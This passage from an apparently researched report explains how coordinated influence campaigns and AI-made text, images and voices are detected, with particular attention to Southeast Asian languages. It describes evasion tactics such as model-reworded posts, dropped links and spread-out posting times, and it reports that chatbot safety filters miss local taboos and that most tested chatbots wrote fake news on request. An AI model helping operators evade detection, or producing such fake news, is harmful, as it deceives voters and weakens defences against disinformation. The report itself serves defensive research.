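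The next step is to link accounts that acted on the same item in the same way within a short time, such as by reposting one message or sharing one web address. A single match is weak evidence of coordination. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) explains that people often share the same link, but rarely do so repeatedly and within a short interval unless something coordinates them. Researchers who studied propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, linked accounts that had retweeted the same tweet within ten seconds of its appearance.

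A ten-second window catches some campaigns and misses others. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 campaigns whose fake accounts were already known. In the Egypt–UAE and Ghana–Nigeria campaigns, even very short windows exposed a group made up mostly of operators more than 80 per cent of the time. In the Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones, short windows exposed almost nothing. Longer windows caught slower campaigns but also picked up ordinary users who had reposted the same things. An analyst who doesn't know an operation's habits should therefore try several windows and expect the longer ones to need more checking.

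Many of the links are coincidence. Thousands of strangers will repost the same typhoon warning, so *Uncovering Coordinated Networks* gives popular tweets less weight and keeps only the most suspicious 0.5 per cent of links. Busy accounts cause a similar problem. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, found that raw counts of matching posts ranked large news channels on Telegram above the fake channels they were looking for, since newsrooms that cover the same events publish similar posts. They corrected for this by dividing the number of matches, c, by a measure of how much the two channels post:

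w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts from each channel. Two news channels with 400 posts each and 20 matches score 20/400, or 0.05. Two campaign channels with 40 posts each, also with 20 matches, score 0.5.

Software then sorts the linked accounts into clusters whose members have stronger ties to each other than chance would produce. The White Helmets data produced two clusters, one attacking the rescuers and the other supporting them. This method cannot distinguish a troll farm from a fan club, and Panayiotou and colleagues note that protest movements and volunteers spreading emergency information leave the same traces.

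People have to judge which clusters are deceptive, by looking at the accounts' age, photographs, history and language, and at whether real people ever reply. Philstar's reporters state how many posts and accounts they examined, on which platforms and over what period, before they describe a pattern. If the evidence does not identify a sponsor, they may say only that an activity potentially aligns with a foreign government's messaging. That is a much weaker finding than attribution, but public evidence often supports nothing stronger.

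The method works very well on operators who do not vary their text. Ichikawa and colleagues started with an archive of every post that X classified as Japanese between May 2024 and March 2026 and picked out the accounts that wrote mostly in Chinese. They stripped out emoji, links, usernames and spaces, then searched for wordings that more than three accounts had posted and that at least one account had posted more than three times. This cleaning was essential because the most common wording appeared in 65.6 million posts, only 2,327 of which had matched exactly before the cleaning.

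They found 734,173 accounts for which such repeats made up at least half of all posts. X had suspended 96.8 per cent of these by the time the researchers checked, against 22 per cent of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts. But fewer than four in ten thousand of the accounts' posts made a political claim. The rest were mostly money offers, good wishes, small talk and meaningless fragments. A government that counted every coordinated Chinese-language account as part of an influence operation would mostly be counting spam. The search also left out AI-reworded text and accounts that wrote mainly in Japanese, the ones likely to influence Japanese voters.

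### What varied AI wording breaks

Researchers rarely have a complete list of a real operation's members, so they struggle to measure what their tools miss. To get around this, Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels and added invented channels to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. About a fifth of the real messages concerned the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. A language model wrote all the posts for the invented channels, each imitating the voice of a real channel. Each invented channel published ten ordinary posts a day and, in most versions, four more that spread a made-up rumour.

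The table gives their results as the chance that a detector ranks a campaign channel above a genuine one, so 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Where it worked | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts (perfect) | Each channel posts its own paraphrase (0.36–0.53) |
| Shared links | Posts carrying one link (perfect) | Posts with no link (no use) |
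| Synchronised posting | All within five minutes (0.95–0.97) | Spread over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
| Similar words | Paraphrased rumours with distinctive names (0.86–0.93) | Only five channels (0.63) |
| Similar meaning, in any language | Four rumour posts a day (1.00) | One vague rumour post a day (0.87–0.94, but see below) |

An operator can avoid the first three signals with little effort by having a model reword each post, leaving out the link, and spreading the posts over an afternoon. Similarity of meaning is harder to hide. The detector converts each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a Russian post and its English translation get similar lists. It found campaigns that mixed the two languages as easily as campaigns in one.

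It failed on quiet campaigns. With one vague rumour per channel per day, the scores still looked respectable, but an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign. In the hardest version, catching 80 per cent of the campaign's channels meant wrongly flagging about 17 per cent of the genuine ones, including about 30 per cent of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 27 per cent of Iranian-aligned ones, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same agencies look coordinated because their output is alike. In a country where the opposition reads and shares the same few outlets, a government tool with this flaw would flag the opposition.

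The researchers also planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram where a language model ran the genuine channels too, and every detector failed. The simulated channels were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real Telegram channels, so the campaigns did not stand out. Some genuine channels also repeated a campaign's rumours in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as members. Real platforms may come to resemble the simulation as people use AI to write more of their posts.

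The planted channels in these tests were probably easier to detect than real operations, because they had only two weeks of history and real operations often use older accounts. The tests also covered only English and Russian.

An Indian influencer told Daepp and colleagues that captions from ChatGPT varied enough to keep fact-checkers from noticing a paid campaign. Investigators can still look for behaviour that is harder to disguise, such as accounts created in batches, accounts that always attack the same people, or the unusual consistency that Olejnik found in AI personas. Nobody has yet shown that consistency can identify AI personas on a live platform, and some human activists are very consistent too.

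### Why most flagged accounts can be genuine

Suppose that 1,000,000 accounts post about politics in a country and that 10,000 of them are fake. A detection tool catches 90 per cent of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine ones. It therefore flags 9,000 fake accounts and 19,800 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so only 31 per cent of the accounts it flags are fake.

The tool is reasonably good, but it flags more genuine accounts than fake ones because genuine accounts are far more numerous. Catching all 10,000 fakes would raise the fake share of flagged accounts to only 34 per cent, while cutting the false positive rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 90 per cent. If only 1,000 of the accounts were fake instead of 10,000, and the tool's error rates stayed as they are, the share would be about 4 per cent.

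Checking 28,800 accounts by hand at ten minutes each takes 4,800 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. If a ministry sent the list to a platform unchecked, it would be asking the platform to remove the accounts of almost 20,000 citizens.

Searching a smaller pool works better. Suppose analysts check only the 10,000 accounts that comment on a few suspicious Pages, and 2,000 of those are fake. The same tool would now flag 1,800 fakes and 160 genuine accounts, so 92 per cent of its flags would be right. Tips from AI companies or allies are valuable in large part because they tell analysts where to look.

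The 2 per cent is also an average. In the Telegram tests, the rate ranged from near zero in one political community to close to a third in another, so an agency needs to measure it for each community before relying on the tool.

### Detectors of AI-made text, images and sound

Software that recognises AI-made material doesn't show whether a post is part of a foreign influence operation, so it can't spare governments this work, though they often hope it will. Ordinary people use AI to translate and polish their posts, and Indian candidates authorised AI dubbing of their own speeches. The American campaign of 2020 in the Philippines predated ChatGPT, so even a perfect AI detector would have missed it.

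Current detectors are also far from perfect, especially on short text. Most give a passage a score and call it machine-made if the score passes a threshold. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three of them on passages of 10 to 200 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Scores for short human texts vary much more than scores for long ones, so more of them cross the line by accident. For a detector whose average score on human text does not change with length, the share of human texts wrongly flagged is

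1 − Φ(z × √(n / n₀))

where n₀ is the length at which someone set the threshold, n is the length of the text, Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, and z is 1.645 for an intended error rate of 5 per cent. A threshold set at 200 tokens should then wrongly flag 36 per cent of ten-token human texts. The measured figure for Binoculars, the best of the three detectors, was 29 per cent.

Setting a separate threshold for each text length fixes the false positives, but the detector then misses most short AI texts. At an error rate of about 5 per cent, Binoculars caught 59 per cent of AI texts at 200 tokens and under 11 per cent at ten. High Five's Taglish comments on Philippine politics were at most ten words long. On 50-word texts, *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) found that one popular detector's catch rate fell from 72 to 32 per cent, while another flagged 61 per cent of human-written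 texts.

Detectors identify AI-run accounts much more accurately when they pool an account's posts than when they judge a single post. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages and trained detectors on the results. On single posts by real AI-run Twitter accounts, their best detectors scored about 0.72, where 0.50 is chance. When they averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, the best reached 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. These accounts were easy to detect, though, since they used an earlier generation of models and researchers had found them because they gave themselves away as bots. Larger models also wrote text that was harder to detect. The researchers warn against banning accounts automatically on such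 evidence.

AI-generated video has also become harder to detect. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading detectors on 2,420 five-second clips of people speaking in public, made with seven recent video generators, and 271 real clips. The detectors scored 44 to 70 out of 100, where 50 is chance, compared with 76 to 94 on an older test. Human viewers, who watched without sound, correctly identified 52.6 per cent of the fakes and 76 per cent of the real clips. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) found that the performance of seven detectors did not reliably carry over to AI videos of crises.

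For images and sound, the most realistic evidence comes from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that had circulated on social media. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), open-source detectors scored roughly half as well on it, and no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy. The collection is two years old, and generators have improved since.

Fact-checkers in Taiwan often start by considering whether a claim is plausible, rather than by running a detector. Before the 2024 election, a video appeared to show an American congressman backing a Taiwanese party. Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, told Daepp and colleagues that she knew it was fake because a real endorsement would have caused an international outcry in the press. This kind of judgement works best for famous people and large claims, and would help little with a recording of a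 provincial governor.

### Provenance marks

A provenance mark records how a file was made. Some marks are metadata attached to the file, such as the Content Credentials that a coalition of technology and media companies developed. Others are invisible watermarks in the picture or sound, such as Google's SynthID. A mark is good evidence that a particular company's tool made or edited the file, but a file without one may still be AI-generated, because operators can use open-weight models that add no mark.

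Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content even when it carries marks identifying it. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and posted them on five platforms in early 2026. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. This is partly because companies write and read different marks. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

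AI companies' detectors cover only their own output. EBU Spotlight, a verification service of Europe's public broadcasters, found that Google's tool could not recognise a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made image. In August 2026, Californian and EU rules began to require many AI providers to offer public detectors. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies that month. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every image its generator had made.

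A journalist in Jakarta can also use these public detectors, so smaller states gain something from other countries' laws. But the journalist has to check with each company separately, and the operators who worry defenders most will not use those companies' tools.

### Who may get platform data

Detecting coordination depends on collecting posts in bulk, which has become much harder since 2023. Until August 2024, reporters and researchers could use Meta's CrowdTangle tool to see which posts were spreading on public Facebook Pages and groups. Meta closed it and now offers the Meta Content Library. Universities and non-profit organisations can apply for access, and an outside academic body reviews the applications. Commercial newsrooms and government agencies do not qualify. In the Philippines, the non-profit newsroom PCIJ can therefore apply, but Philstar, a commercial newsroom that does similar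 work, cannot. When the library opened, it also excluded posts from ordinary profiles with small followings, the kind most fake commenters use.

X ended free access to its data interface in 2023. Its new prices ran from $100 a month for a small allowance to $5,000 a month for a larger one, and packages for big customers reportedly started at about $42,000 a month. X has revised its prices since, but a study like the Japanese one, which covered every post in a language over 23 months, is still too expensive for most newsrooms and many universities.

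The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers, including some at non-profits, access to public data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request data that platforms don't make public. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. These rights cover only research into risks within the EU, so they can help a team studying a campaign against Romanian voters but not one studying a campaign against Filipino voters. No Southeast Asian state gives its researchers comparable rights.

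A lack of data also limits what researchers know about detection. Trokhymovych and colleagues exported Telegram chats by hand and had no Reddit posts from after October 2018. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could collect a million messages because Telegram's official interface lets outsiders read public channels. The best public tests of coordination detection therefore come from Telegram, but much of the political argument in the Philippines and Taiwan takes place on Facebook, which gives outsiders far less access.

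### Who does the looking

France is one of the few states that run a public detection agency. The agency, VIGINUM, set up in 2021, works with publicly accessible content, publishes technical reports and operates under a decree that limits what it may collect. The organisations in Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines differ widely from VIGINUM and from one another.

| Outfit | Who does the work | Method | Main output |
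|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan AI Labs | Engineers at a private non-profit laboratory | Software that groups accounts by shared behaviour | Reports on suspicious groups and the stories they push |
| Doublethink Lab | Researchers at a civil-society group in Taipei | Open-source investigation, including of leaked documents | Public reports on operations, themes and suppliers |
| Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety | Scientists in a Singapore government programme | Development of tools to detect deepfakes and verify content | Software and research |
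| Philstar and PCIJ | Reporters and editors | Manual collection, interviews, documents and fact-checking | Articles, fact checks and some datasets |

Taiwan AI Labs' approach is the closest to the coordination method described above and has the same weakness. It can find groups of accounts that behave alike, but their behavior still has to be explained. Doublethink Lab can sometimes do this. Its work on the GoLaxy files covered a company, its products and its databases, which a map of accounts would not have revealed. Taiwan benefits from having both organizations because each can check the other and neither is part of the government.

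Taiwan's government also does its own count of inauthentic accounts. Its main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, reported 28,216 for 2024. Outsiders would need the list of accounts or the method's error rate to judge that number, for the reasons given in the worked example.

Singapore opened its centre in 2024 as part of a S$50 million research programme. Its funding is more secure than any newsroom's, but it focuses on deepfakes and content authentication, where detectors go out of date fastest. DF26's results suggest that such a centre has to retest its tools against each new generation of video models. The tools can help an investigator check a doubtful clip, but someone else has to work out who is spreading it.

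Malaysia's case shows the limits of a map of foreign influence made abroad. The Cyfluence Research Center mapped Chinese influence there on X and Instagram between August 2025 and February 2026 and sorted it into three tiers. The first is eight state media outlets with a combined 79 million followers, and the second is embassies, ministries and spokespeople. The third mixes hyperactive fake accounts with commentators such as The Grayzone, an American website. Only the fake accounts would count as an influence operation, because state media and diplomats speaking under their own names, and a website publishing its own opinions, are engaged in open persuasion. The map also leaves out Facebook, TikTok and WhatsApp.

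Philippine reporters collect data by hand and can't match the scale of the Taiwanese or Japanese work. But their local language skills, sources in politics and marketing, and habit of asking people for comment can help them identify the client behind a suspicious cluster of accounts. In 2024 Philstar documented Chinese accounts amplifying talk of civil war after former president Rodrigo Duterte called for Mindanao, the large southern island, to secede. Its current project depends on European Union money provided through Internews, a media-support organisation. If that grant ended, the Philippines could lose some of its detection capacity for reasons unrelated to the threat.

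## How well do moderation and detection work in local languages?

The Telegram tests of coordination detection covered only English and Russian, and most detectors of AI-made text and speech were built on English. Moderation and detection tools do worse in the languages Filipinos, Indonesians and Thais use to argue about politics, but how much worse varies widely. Large language models that judge whether a message is harmful typically score a few points out of 100 lower. Detectors of AI-written text or cloned voices can fail outright, and recover only after retraining on local material.

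### Why tools weaken outside English

Moderation software learns from posts that people have labelled, for example as hateful or harmless, and small languages have few labelled posts. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) gathered public collections of such posts and found 3,913 in Malay and 6,077 in Thai. Its Tagalog collection was 10,000 election tweets that other researchers had published in 2019, so a model trained on it learns old insults. The shortage is worse for detecting AI-written text. *DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a test with 3.46 million samples in eight commercially important languages, none of them Southeast Asian.

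Code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one message, is an added problem because researchers tend to discard mixed text. *IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested AI-text detection in Tamil, Hindi and Telugu, excluded any sample in which more than 5 per cent of the text was outside the language's own script. Ng and colleagues preferred sentences in a single language, to keep their comparisons clean, and left Taglish and its Indonesian equivalent for later work. These choices are reasonable for an experiment, but neither test shows how well a tool works on comments like High Five's.

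A change of alphabet can defeat a detector completely. People in Kazakhstan write Kazakh in Cyrillic, but the country is officially moving to a Latin-based alphabet. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) found that machine-written Kazakh in the new alphabet got past every detector tested unless software first converted it to Cyrillic. Tamil typed in Latin letters may also get past detectors, but Devalla and colleagues did not test this.

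There is little evidence that tones make written text harder for models, though researchers often blame them too. Ng and colleagues suggest that tones make Thai and Vietnamese harder, but in their results Vietnamese has the highest average score and Tagalog, which has no tones, has the lowest. Tones are more likely to cause problems for tools that process audio.

Some messages make sense only to people who know the place. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) had four people label each item in one part of its test, and they disagreed more about local subjects than about general ones. In Thailand, for example, insulting members of the royal family is a crime and criticising them is not, but some Thais consider even criticism unsafe. A test set translated from English would not include such a case.

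### SEAHateCheck and the limits of short-text moderation

SEAHateCheck is among the most thorough public tests of moderation models in the region's languages. It tests whether models recognise hate speech, but an influence operation may not use any. A network of fake accounts could politely repeat Beijing's claims to a reef without being flagged by such a model. The results are still useful because they show how well models understand short texts in local languages, and because some campaigns do attack minorities, like the Indonesian buzzers' posts about Rohingya refugees.

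The test covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Its results also include an earlier companion test, SGHateCheck, for Malay, Mandarin, Tamil and Singlish, Singapore's local English. The researchers began with 655 sentence templates from an English test called HateCheck. Each template checks one skill, such as recognising a threat, an insult phrased as a question, or a sentence that quotes abuse to condemn it. Language models drafted most of the translations, and two native speakers per language edited or replaced them. Local experts used each country's laws to choose the groups named in the sentences, so the Philippine version includes people living with HIV and the Thai version includes vulnerable workers.

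Filling in the templates produced more than 31,000 sentences. Three native speakers per language checked 16,415 of them, and the researchers kept the 13,579 that all three labelled the same way and none found unnatural. The sentences average about ten words, about as long as a High Five comment.

SEA-LION, a regional language model from Singapore, wrote a second set of 19,802 sentences that is more colloquial but less reliable. The researchers picked SEA-LION over another model because it refused fewer requests for hateful sentences. Native speakers checked 400 of the sentences and judged 72 per cent good.

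The researchers then ran 12 models on both sets. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged sentences that are hateful with the share of hateful sentences the model catches. A perfect score is 100. The table gives results on the checked set, before any extra training.

| Language | Average of the 12 models | Best model (OpenAI's o3) | Weakest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 78 | 88 | 72 |
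| Indonesian | 74 | 89 | 65 |
| Singlish | 74 | 83 | 64 |
| Malay | 72 | 86 | 64 |
| Thai | 71 | 80 | 57 |
| Mandarin | 70 | 83 | 62 |
| Tamil | 69 | 86 | 55 |
| Tagalog | 67 | 83 | 54 |

The strongest model performs about as well in small languages as in large ones, and scores higher in Tamil than in Mandarin. Weaker models' scores vary widely between languages. The test has no standard-English baseline, and its Mandarin and Singlish versions include extra sentences with disguised spelling, so it can't measure exactly how much performance drops in each language.

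Most models handle threats and slurs well. They fail when they must follow the meaning of a whole sentence or two, such as an insult the speaker denies, an implied insult, or a "they" that refers to a group in the previous sentence. They also do worse on abuse of disabled people and people with HIV than on abuse of religious and ethnic groups. o3's score in Tagalog fell from 83 to 75 on the more colloquial set.

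The models did worst on counter-speech, in which someone repeats a hateful remark to condemn it. This is a serious weakness in defending against propaganda, because a Filipino who quotes a fake account's claim to rebut it uses the same words as the fake account. A tool that searches for the claim will probably also flag the journalists and fact-checkers who answer it.

Extra training on up to 5,000 labelled posts per language helped some of the weaker models a lot. The SEA-LION model in the test rose from 58 to 74 in Tagalog. Gemma, an open-weight model from Google, rose from 83 to 89 in Vietnamese, overtaking o3. But Ministral, a small French model, fell from 67 to 56 in Indonesian, where fewer than a third of the training posts were hateful. Counter-speech scores also improved, but many models still scored below chance.

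### Safety filters on chatbots

AI companies use filters to block harmful requests to their chatbots and harmful answers from them. These filters are one of the first obstacles for an influence operator who uses a commercial chatbot. Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models and four commercial filtering services in Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Thai, Vietnamese, Burmese and Tamil. Native speakers wrote or corrected the 21,640 samples, and each local-language sample has an English version for comparison.

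On average, the filters scored five to six points lower in the local languages than in English, on a 100-point scale of how reliably they rank harmful items above harmless ones. Tamil and Burmese had the lowest scores in every part of the test. The table shows the results for user requests. Its last two columns cover requests based on local taboos, such as asking a chatbot to promote something that Thais consider forbidden.

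| Filter | General requests, English | General requests, local languages | Local taboos, English | Local taboos, local languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 92 | 65 | 60 |
| SEA-LION v4 (27B) | 91 | 89 | 65 | 65 |
| LlamaGuard-3 (8B) | 94 | 90 | 57 | 47 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88 | 78 | 46 | 40 |
| Google Model Armor | 79 | 73 | 40 | 34 |
| LionGuard-2 | 86 | 73 | 47 | 42 |

Large general models lose little performance when the language changes, while some purpose-built filters lose ten points or more. LionGuard-2 may do better at its intended task than its average here, because GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, built it for Singapore's languages and the average also includes Thai and Burmese.

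The filters struggled far more with local knowledge than with local languages. They handled requests that merely mention local people or festivals well, but on requests that required understanding a local taboo, the average score was about 36 points lower than on general requests, in English as well as in the local languages. Translating everything into English first, a common workaround for small languages, would therefore not fix the problem. Part of the drop is probably due to the scoring method, because many of the taboo requests were borderline, the researchers counted borderline requests as safe, and this kind of score falls when harmful items are rarer.

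Tasawong and colleagues also found that most of the chatbots they tested readily wrote fake news about Southeast Asian subjects when asked. The researchers left out Khmer and Lao because they could not find annotators who passed their qualification test. The study therefore has no results for Cambodia, where the dating-scam centre that targeted Indonesians was probably based.

### AI-written text, images and voices

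Ozaman's study of Kazakh text is the clearest evidence of what happens when an institution downloads an English detector and uses it on another language. The study tested five widely downloaded detectors on text that included 3,811 human-written passages from before ChatGPT's release, some of them student essays. One detector flagged 81 per cent of the human passages as machine-written, and another flagged 80 per cent of the essays. A third flagged nothing, human or machine.

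These errors would mainly affect honest people. If one text in twenty were machine-written, 93 per cent of one popular detector's flags and 97 per cent of another's would be wrong. When Ozaman set stricter thresholds, so that the tools flagged only about 1 per cent of human text, none caught more than 1.3 per cent of the machine text.

A detector trained on Kazakh examples did far better. It wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of human passages and caught 85 per cent of text from the AI models represented in its training data. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because Ozaman chose the final settings after seeing test results.

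Tamil shows the same pattern. The best detector that Devalla and colleagues trained on Tamil averaged 95 out of 100 on tests with unfamiliar subjects, unfamiliar AI models and deliberately disguised text, while the best one without Tamil training averaged 77. However, every text in the test was at least 400 tokens long, many times the length of a typical comment. People are not a sure substitute for detection software. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) found that human judges spotted AI text in English and Chinese more than 87.6 per cent of the time, but did worse in Vietnamese and Japanese.

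For images that contain writing, such as fake posters and screenshots, detection can work better in some local languages than in English. *TextFake* (2026) found that three specialised detectors averaged 87 per cent accuracy on Burmese images, 73 on Tagalog, 69 on Indonesian and 62 on Vietnamese, compared with 58 on English. The paper's explanation is that image generators draw English cleanly because they have seen so much of it, while complex Burmese letters come out with telltale flaws. The 56 per cent accuracy on Thai does not fit this explanation neatly.

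Cloned voices are a more urgent problem, since a short recording of a politician can circulate in private chats where outsiders cannot examine it. In *Bridging the SEA Gap*, Chetia Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2026) tested a detector trained on English and Chinese. It was right 94 per cent of the time on recordings in those languages, but 71 per cent of the time in Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Vietnamese, Tamil and Hindi. Adding regional recordings to the training data raised the same design's accuracy to 87 per cent. A small new model from the same team reached 98 per cent, or 92 per cent with a quarter of the training data, and took about 1.2 seconds per clip.

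The fakes in that study were real recordings that software had compressed and rebuilt, so each speaker still said the original words. A propagandist would want a cloned voice to say something new, so the high scores may not apply to that kind of fake.

A country without recordings in its own languages can train an audio deepfake detector on recordings in other languages, provided those languages are varied. In *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Um and Kim (2026) tested detectors across six languages, always on languages left out of training. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes as often as it flags real voices. It averaged 4 per cent after training on five languages and 15 per cent after training on one. Training on two unrelated languages worked much better than training on two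 related ones. With one widely used speech model, the error was 3 per cent after training on one South Asian and one Southeast Asian language, and 11 per cent after training on two from the same area. An agency in Jakarta should therefore train on Tamil or Hindi recordings as well as Malay ones. The paper's method, which removes the part of the signal that identifies the language, cut errors by a further 9 to 17 per cent.

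Neither study covers Filipino, Burmese or Khmer. Coverage is better for Taiwan and Singapore. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026), a contest for detectors of altered recordings, includes Taiwanese Mandarin, Singapore English and Vietnamese, although the Taiwanese share is only 5 per cent.

### False alarms when the tool is weaker

The earlier example, which showed why most flagged accounts can be genuine, assumed a tool that caught 90 per cent of fake accounts and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of genuine ones. Suppose that in a local language the same tool catches only 60 per cent of fake accounts and wrongly flags 6 per cent of genuine ones. These figures are illustrative, but some of the Kazakh results were worse.

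In the same population of a million accounts, 10,000 of them fake, the tool now flags 6,000 fake accounts and 59,400 genuine ones. Of these 65,400 flags, 9 per cent are correct, and the tool misses the other 4,000 fakes. At ten minutes per account, checking the flagged accounts would take 10,900 hours, or nearly six years of one person's work.

As in the earlier example, false alarms cause most of the damage. Restoring the catch rate to 90 per cent would make only 13 per cent of flags correct, while cutting the false alarm rate back to 2 per cent would make 23 per cent correct. An agency with little money should therefore work on reducing false alarms in the local language before trying to catch more fakes.

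That work can take little effort, because software often ranks items sensibly but sets the threshold for flagging them in the wrong place. A few hundred texts known to be human-written are enough to adjust the threshold. Ozaman used 391 and calculated that an intended false-positive rate of 1 per cent would in practice fall between 0.4 and 2.6 per cent. Tasawong and colleagues found that two safety filters worked best with a threshold of about 0.1 instead of the customary 0.5. A new threshold can't help a tool that ranks items no better than chance, as the English detectors do on Kazakh.

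Narrowing the search to suspicious Pages helps a weak tool even more than a good one. In the earlier example, where 2,000 of the 10,000 accounts commenting on a few such Pages are fake, the weaker tool would flag 1,200 fakes and 480 genuine accounts. About 71 per cent of its flags would be right, eight times the share when it searches the whole country.

### How many moderators read the language?

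Human moderators can catch what software misses, if enough of them are working and they know the language. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the number of moderators and the accuracy of automated moderation for each official EU language. X's first report under the rule, in late 2023, listed 2,294 moderators for English, 81 for German and 52 for French.

Romanians can look up these figures for their language because it is an official EU language. Filipinos, Indonesians and Malaysians have no such right and depend on what platforms choose to publish. The Philippine election commission cannot learn from a worldwide total, or a count of languages covered, how many moderators read Cebuano, whether they also cover other languages, or how often the software misjudges Taglish. Error rates would be more useful than staffing figures, because a platform could employ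 hundreds of Tagalog speakers and still leave most decisions to a classifier that cannot distinguish a quotation from an insult.

### Do small languages protect a country?

The poor performance of AI in small languages also affects the people who run influence operations. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which groups of AI agents run campaigns with little supervision, focusing on Africa and mainly on Mali and Ethiopia. They argue that weak models make such campaigns clumsier in under-represented languages, but that the shortage of data behind those weak models also weakens moderation, fact-checking and attribution. They call this a "double asymmetry" and conclude that small languages should not be treated simply as protective barriers, though they did not test the argument.

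There is some evidence that AI's weakness in local languages hampers attackers. The flawed Burmese lettering in AI images is one example. In Kazakh, Ozaman found that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, sometimes switched alphabets in the middle of a word. A native speaker thought that seven of 48 machine-written passages that had passed the filters for such faults read like translations. This is weak evidence, since the same reader thought that five of 52 human-written passages did too.

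However, Schroeder and colleagues list four ways attackers can get around the problem: mixing languages, writing in a dominant regional or colonial language, using images and sound, and hiring local people. Two of these already appear in the Philippine cases, where Nine-emdash Line posted in English and High Five used local staff.

Platforms also need a more reliable model than operators do. An operator can generate ten comments and have one fluent employee pick the best to post. A platform has to judge every comment, including the genuine ones, and its mistakes can silence real people.

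Better models will probably help the attackers first. The gap between languages was already small for the strongest systems in these tests, which date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. An operator needs only a few hundred good posts and can afford to have the best model write them. A platform that screens millions of posts a day is more likely to use small, cheap models, which have the widest gap between languages. In Tasawong and colleagues' general test, the smallest filter, PolyGuard's 0.5B version, scored 91 in English and 76 in the local languages, while GPT-4o scored 95 and 92.

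Text from models that specialise in a local language can also be harder to detect. At a strict threshold, a detector that Ozaman trained on Kazakh caught 47 per cent of passages from KazLLM and 63 per cent from Sherkala, two Kazakh-built models that anyone can download. Training on their output did not reliably fix this.

On balance, this evidence suggests that weak language tools hurt defenders more than attackers. A small language still gives some protection against a distant operator who has no local staff and posts whatever the model produces, but little against an operator who hires a local agency, such as a marketing firm in Manila.

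### Regional models and classifiers

Several teams in Southeast Asia are building their own tools. The best known is SEA-LION, a family of open-weight language models from AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. In December 2023 Singapore announced a S$70 million national effort to develop language models for the region, building on SEA-LION.

AI Singapore builds its current SEA-LION models by taking open-weight models from foreign companies, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and training them further on regional text. In Tasawong and colleagues' test, this training made little difference by itself, with the SEA-LION version of Gemma averaging 84.2 and plain Gemma 83.8. But when the researchers told the models to consider the norms of the country concerned, SEA-LION's score on taboo requests in local languages rose seven points, while GPT-4o's fell one or two. The extra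 training seems to have given SEA-LION local knowledge that it used only when told to consider local norms.

The same group has since built a dedicated filter, described in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026). It comes in three sizes and covers Burmese, English, Tagalog, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Few labelled examples existed, so the group had language models write 870,000 per language, on 53 subjects such as food, festivals and politics. Each prompt came with a country and an invented speaker, because neighbouring countries may observe a shared custom differently. For example, people bathe statues of the Buddha at the start of the Songkran new year festival in Myanmar and at the end of it in Thailand.

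Another model labelled each example ten times and averaged its answers. This was more than a hundred times slower than an ordinary filter, which is acceptable for preparing training data but too slow to screen live posts. Thirty-two native speakers then checked 100 samples each. They rated 80 per cent good and 8 per cent poor, and most of the poor ones were in Burmese.

The largest SEA-Guard model scored 79.5 on requests and 75.2 on answers in the group's test of regional content. Google's ShieldGemma, the strongest rival on requests, scored 75.1 and 55.2. Scores for different languages were less than a point apart. The improvement is modest, and largely the same team built both the filter and the test, so an outside test would be useful.

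Other projects are smaller. *SEALGuard* (2025) adapts a general multilingual model to filter unsafe prompts in Southeast Asian languages. The safety section of *SEA-HELM* (2025), a general test of language models, began with toxicity detection in Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and Filipino.

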